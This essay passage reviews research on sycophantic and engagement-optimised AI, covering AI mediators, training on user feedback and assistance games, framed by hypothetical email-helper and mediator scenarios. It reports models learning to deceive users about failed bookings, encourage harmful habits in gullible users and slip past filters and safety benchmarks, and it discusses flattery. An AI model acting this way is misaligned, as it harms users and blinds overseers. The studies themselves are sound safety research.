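In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied an effect close to the damage the Email Helper does to relations between people. Eleven language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did when answering the same kinds of requests for advice. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

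Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with an affirming or a critical chatbot.

| Effect of affirming advice, compared with critical advice | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
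|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies as 9 to 15% better in quality, and in the live chat they rated themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. When participants believed a reply came from an AI rather than a person, they trusted it less, but it swayed their judgment just as much. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The Email Helper's private notes similarly give Julia no chance to speak for herself.

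The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them conciliatory. Some people in the live chats may also have been in the right, and if so, they weren't wrong to feel surer. After one session, participants reported what they intended to do, not what they did.

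This evidence supports the general idea behind the email story better than the specific events in it. Optimising for user ratings seems to favour reassurance, while optimising for engagement with a feed favours anger and, to a lesser extent, anxiety. The Email Helper's proxy is whether the user sends a draft, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Milli and colleagues tested whether making people nervous makes them more likely to send one.

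### Suggested replies in real conversations

The experiment whose product most resembles the Email Helper found evidence of the opposite effect. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. Some participants got suggestions from Google's "smart reply" system, which offers ready-made responses to an incoming message. Neither person knew whether the other had the feature.

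People who could use smart replies did so, and the replies made up about 14% of all messages. When a person used more smart replies, their partner found them more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people gave worse ratings for cooperation and warmth to partners they suspected of using smart replies. They were poor at telling who was using the replies, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspicion and actual use, so some participants lost goodwill over messages they had written themselves.

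The benefit probably came from the system's cheerful tone. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues gave some pairs negative suggestions, and those conversations became more negative than the ones with Google's suggestions. The change was almost entirely in the suggested messages, and what people typed on their own hardly differed. So a helper's tone gets into people's correspondence, but the experiment gives little evidence that it changes how they write unaided, which would have to happen for frank messages to disappear as they do in the story.

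The system was older and much simpler. It offered no private explanations, and the experiments did not train it on which suggestions people accepted, so it could not drift towards whatever got messages sent. The conversations averaged less than seven minutes. The result shows that AI help with writing isn't harmful in itself, but Critch and Russell never claimed it was.

The finding about suspicion suggests that the story could end the same way without faulty training. If everyone knows that helpers are common, people may start to doubt the sincerity of every warm message. They may equally stop caring, as they did with printed greetings cards.

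### AI mediators

Some commercial mediators already use AI. McLaughlin's *AI and Mediation* (2026) lists a Singapore service that helps prepare cases, an AI-assisted settlement tool in British Columbia and a Californian platform where the mediator is an AI avatar.

AI seems to be good at calming people down in the short run. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o playing the angry buyer. An AI mediator based on GPT-5 joined 55 of the disputes, human crowd workers mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. After the AI mediator's messages, negative emotion in the sellers' writing fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fall significantly with human mediators or with none.

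The evidence for better deals is weaker. Two sides can both gain if they care about different things, for instance if the buyer mostly wants a refund and the seller mostly wants a bad review taken down. The AI mediator's advantage over human mediators in the two sides' combined points grew with the potential for such gains, but this trend fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Buyers or sellers walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, differences small enough to be chance. The human mediators were also novices with a page of instructions, and the language model that scored emotions agreed only moderately with human raters.

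The Corrupt Mediator tends to make agreements complicated, and the AI mediator's proposals could be elaborate too. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. The dispute covered only a refund, two reviews and apologies, but in the examples Hale and Gratch print, the AI also brings in return shipping and a 20% store credit, while the human mediators just urge both sides to compromise. Two examples are weak evidence, and good mediators often find a deal by adding terms. Still, the examples fit the suspicion that even a short-sighted tool would settle disputes by adding clauses.

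Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared AI with professional mediators, but only in the private conversation that prepares someone for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with imaginary roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Trust and confidence rose about equally with both kinds of mediator, but 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed the student, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important (−0.36). The AI seems to have made students more entrenched in their positions, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found, though the groups were small.

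Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and affirm less, and tested it on 22 more students. Affirmation fell to 16.8%. The students' trust in the mediator still rose, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. A company that judged its mediator only by users' trust might well have kept the flattering version.

AI advice on real wars is still poor by professional standards. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a conflict-resolution organisation, asked six leading chatbots for advice on situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five IFIT researchers marked each answer on ten aspects of good practice. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025), which describes the test, concludes that the chatbots gave dangerous advice without basic checks that any human mediator would make. The average score was 26.7 out of 100. A year later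 it was 37.1, according to IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026). ChatGPT did best with 47.0, just below the pass mark of 50. IFIT set the standard and marked the answers itself, so the rise in scores is more informative than the scores themselves. These failures also differ from the Corrupt Mediator's, since that software settles disputes well.

Diplomats do not seem close to handing over their negotiations to AI. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, a CSIS report on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds argue that AI should support human mediators, for instance by translating, summarizing and checking whether the parties are keeping to an agreement. They recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios. But they also describe mediation teams as small, short of time and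 unable to keep up with fragmented information, which is almost exactly why Mediation.AI's customers buy its tools.

### The second dispute

The Corrupt Mediator causes harm after the first settlement, and neither Hale and Gratch nor Bergen and Kraus followed participants past that point. Hale and Gratch's disputes ended with a deal or a walkout, and Bergen and Kraus's students never negotiated at all. To find out whether AI settlements lead to new disputes, researchers would have to bring the same parties back many times and count how often an earlier agreement caused the next dispute.

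The mediators in these experiments were also general-purpose models working from written instructions, and their training had not rewarded them for bringing users back. The results show what an AI mediator can do before a company optimises it for engagement. A company could start with a tool as helpful as Hale and Gratch's and, through that optimisation, still end up with the corrupt mediator in the story.

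Dependence is the hardest part to test, because foreign ministries lose their skills over years and can't be reproduced in a laboratory. The only evidence so far is anecdotes about individuals. The slides of a *Presentation on AI and Mediation* (2026) quote a mediator with 25 years of experience who gave up AI after a short trial because it was "killing the skills that made me a mediator". The mediator was surprised at how quickly this had happened, but noticed it and could stop, unlike Mediation.AI's customers.

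## What would prevent such harms, and do the remedies work?

### Asking people how they are

The simplest remedy is to measure how a product affects people separately from how much they use it, which the Email Helper's makers thought of too late. If the company had regularly asked users how they felt about their email, it would probably have noticed the rise in anxiety, since people can report that they are anxious without knowing why. It would have seen users' mood fall while their acceptance of the tool's suggestions rose, and could have looked for the cause.

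The measure has to track benefit, though, and companies can get this wrong. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained versions of its chatbot to earn more of the heart reactions that users can attach to a reply. The team wanted a signal that reflected long-term satisfaction, so it checked which reactions predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week. Hearts were the best predictor, with each 10-percentage-point increase associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But this test measures only whether people keep using the chatbot. The Email Helper's anxious explanations might well have passed it too, because nervous users have a reason to come back.

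It also matters when a company asks users for feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop in a simulated online store with help from a chatbot. Half of them used a version trained on customers' immediate satisfaction, and gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 right after deciding what to buy. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65. An email user may learn how a message was received only days later, if at all, and a government may wait years to see how a treaty works out.

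Even a well-timed survey of users would leave out Julia, who receives the emails but never chose the product. The company would have to survey recipients as well as senders. A decline spread over years may also hardly show in people's answers, because they tend to compare today with last month. In the Corrupt Mediator, the staff are sincerely satisfied, so the people to ask are those who have to live with the treaty, such as exporters and the officials who inherit it.

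### Correcting the training

Measuring a harm doesn't remove it, so the company would also have to change what the system learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how hard this is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it further on four kinds of conversation, using feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones.

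| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy: a user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking: a booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics: a user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

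The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gullible or over-dependent. Even when just 2% were, the model learned to encourage these users' habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It could also learn to target users by an arbitrary cue. In one test the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful advice to those who liked red.

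The researchers tried two corrections. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could have given a developer false confidence. They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. The filter missed much of this steering, although it had been instructed to treat hiding an error from the user as deception.

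This 2024 result comes from a small model tested with simulated users and a booking tool that always failed. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small by current standards. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge and did not try to estimate how often it would.

Meta's experiment with hearts used real people, and its results were milder. Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each. The version trained most strongly for hearts earned 28% more of them but scored 16% lower on a separate measure of helpfulness. Its tone became bubbly, and it started saying goodbye for no reason, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. A more lightly trained version earned about 10% more hearts and lost only 4% in helpfulness. So a second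 measure and lighter training did limit the damage. But the team checked the replies by hand and with software that rates how positive a text is, and admits that these checks can miss finer changes. They could easily miss harm aimed at one user in fifty.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. To a first approximation, this happens when replies that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. The same reasoning fits the Email Helper, whose anxious explanations are accepted more often than plain ones. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. A similar penalty might have prevented the Email Helper's harm,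 but only if its makers had known to look for anxiety.

User feedback may not be entirely to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. In one, paid raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

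AI judges are not a safe replacement for these raters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues told a judge to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model it trained agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge was told to play those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Personal information, which an email helper can draw from the user's whole correspondence, had a larger effect, even without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

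Liang and colleagues offer the most promising correction. Their method shows the simulated customer a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for feedback. The chatbot's sales talk can't affect that outcome, so raising false hopes no longer improves the feedback. People who shopped with the resulting chatbot rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 once they knew how their purchases had turned out. Only 23% regretted their purchase, compared with 64% for the ordinary version. On a scale where buying nothing scores 0, customers of the new chatbot averaged 0.43, while those of the ordinary version averaged −0.16 and so would have done better without it. However, the method needs a believable simulation of what happens after the feedback is normally given. That is feasible for a television purchase, harder for Julia's feelings, and probably infeasible for a treaty's effects over thirty years.

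### Treating a click as evidence

A more ambitious remedy is to stop rewarding clicks altogether. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. Its two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possible preferences and narrows them down by watching what the human does.

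In one of their examples, the two players make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. If the human considered only the value of her own items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But the robot might then conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Both players therefore benefit when she teaches the robot her preferences and it learns from her choices.

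The Email Helper could also treat a click as a clue to whether the user benefits from a message. In another invented example, half of its drafts are good, meaning a fully informed user would want to send them. Anxious explanations don't change how many good drafts users send, but they lead users to send more of the bad ones.

| Invented example, per 100 drafts | Plain explanations | Anxious explanations |
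|---|---|---|
| Good drafts sent (out of 50) | 45 | 45 |
| Bad drafts sent (out of 50) | 15 | 21 |
| All drafts sent | 60 | 66 |
| Chance that a sent draft was good | 75% | 68% |

A helper rewarded per click does better with anxious explanations, but in an assistance game it does worse with them, because the six extra messages are all bad for the user and each click becomes a less reliable clue to what the user wants. Critch and Russell point out more generally that deceiving the user distorts the system's information about what it is supposed to achieve. Racketeering also fails, because a problem for the user is a loss for the system. A user's attempt to switch the system off is evidence that it isn't helping.

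All this assumes that the helper knows how anxiety affects clicking. If it wrongly treats people as equally discerning whatever the explanation, it will take the extra clicks as a sign that anxious explanations come with better drafts, and the original problem will recur. Critch and Russell acknowledge that assistance games can malfunction when their designers get the parameters wrong, and cite papers by Carey and by Milli and Dragan. Milli and Dragan's paper concerns robots that misjudge whether a person is teaching or just acting. In the paperclip game, a human who isn't thinking about the robot makes two paperclips when θ is 0.51. A robot that mistakes this for teaching then makes 90 more.

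Sharing the user's goals doesn't guarantee openness either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, studies games in which neither the human nor the assistant sees everything. It proves that even a perfectly aligned assistant must sometimes hide information from the human. One reason is that some people may make better decisions when shown fewer details. An overworked treaty official is such a person, so an assistant could have a good reason to keep clauses out of sight. From outside, this would be hard to tell apart from the Corrupt Mediator's behaviour.

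### When the system changes what people want

The original assistance game assumes fixed preferences. In the Email Helper story, preferences change, and users who have grown wary may sincerely want more warnings. Critch and Russell concede that the simplest assistance games don't handle such changes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which version of a person an AI system should serve when it can change what that person wants. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, so the first exposure counts as −100, but it also turns him into a believer who values each later exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, would convert him, because the total becomes positive at the third exposure.

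A system that serves only Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a believer, it will keep him one, even if he later begins to doubt. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original wish would push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules. Each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the system often did nothing. One of the cautious rules permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, this rules out any action by the system. The Email Helper might lose little usefulness under this rule, since both the relaxed user and the wary one would probably prefer a plain draft to none. The rule would be harder to apply to a therapist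 or a teacher, whose job is to change people.

### Serving several parties at once

An assistance game with one user protects Julia only as far as the user cares about her. Critch and Russell therefore want a four-player game, in which the creators and the rest of society count as well. The creators want revenue and the users want help, and neither group suffers the harm done to everyone else. Adding players makes the system's objective less clear than it is with a single user, because somebody has to decide how much each player's interests count, and Critch and Russell offer no rule for this.

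TASRA sketches a training exercise that would go part of the way toward preventing such harms. Alice can see the goal of a video game, but only Bob, on the other side of the world, has the controller. An AI assistant suggests messages that Alice can send to Bob without penalty, but she loses points for writing her own. The assistant's score is Bob's result in the game minus the penalty for Alice's writing, so it gains little if she sends a suggestion that doesn't help him. The Email Helper's training lacked a reward that depended on what happened at the recipient's end. The exercise can provide one because a video game has a score, which friendships and treaties lack.

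Even if a mediator knows exactly what each party wants, the parties may disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, neither of whom has seen it. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. They could tell the robot to split the cake evenly, which gives each 20, or to give it all to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, so both prefer it to an even split.

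Yet whatever the colour, one party gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30, when an even split would have produced 40. Both parties prefer this deal only because each is confident of winning.

Critch and Russell proved that this holds for any deal that can't be made better for one party without making it worse for another, when each party judges the deal by its own beliefs. The system can give each party's interests a fixed weight if the parties share beliefs, but otherwise it has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what actually happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her interests then count nine times as much as his, because she gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and he gave it 0.1. The party with the worse forecasts gradually loses influence over a system that is supposed to serve both.

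The treaty that a mediator between states can most easily get signed may therefore be a hidden bet. Suppose two countries share a river, and one expects wet decades while the other expects dry ones. A treaty that gives the first country most of the water in wet years and the second most of it in dry years will look excellent to both. One of them will end up short of water and may then break the treaty, but a mediator rewarded at the signing has no incentive to prevent this. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets have been settled.

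They suggest making such bets explicit, mainly because they hope this would make contracts more attractive. It would also protect a government that hadn't noticed it was betting, but it wouldn't help two governments that understand the bet and are both sure of winning. Those governments would need a limit on the stakes, such as a guaranteed minimum of water for each side, and each might resent it as a concession.

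### What outside audits can add

Most of these remedies require the creators to know what to look for, and in a "worse than expected" case they don't. An outside auditor may not know either. The audit in Harmful A/B Testing failed because the system was too opaque, so Critch and Russell call for AI whose decisions people can interpret. They also want society to examine companies with interactive algorithms continually, as it does food and drug companies. Their example is lead in food, which can slowly damage mental health even though the amount in any one meal is too small to notice.

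The comparison suggests that auditors should start with the effects. They can find out whether people trust written messages less than they did five years ago without understanding how an email helper works internally. An outside body can survey the whole population, including people like Julia, and continue for longer than a product team would. It can also compare countries that got the feature early with countries that got it late. This wouldn't prove what caused a decline in trust, but it would give the company a reason to investigate.

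Testing the system itself is harder for outsiders. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were gullible. The models' written reasoning was no more revealing, because it nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. An AI judge could recognise the blatant cases, but only in conversations like those used in training, which outsiders don't normally have.

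An auditor would therefore need access to realistic conversations. Some users of an email helper might agree to share their private emails. Governments would be much less willing to hand over confidential records of negotiations between states, so auditors of a mediator might have to work from published treaties and trade figures instead.
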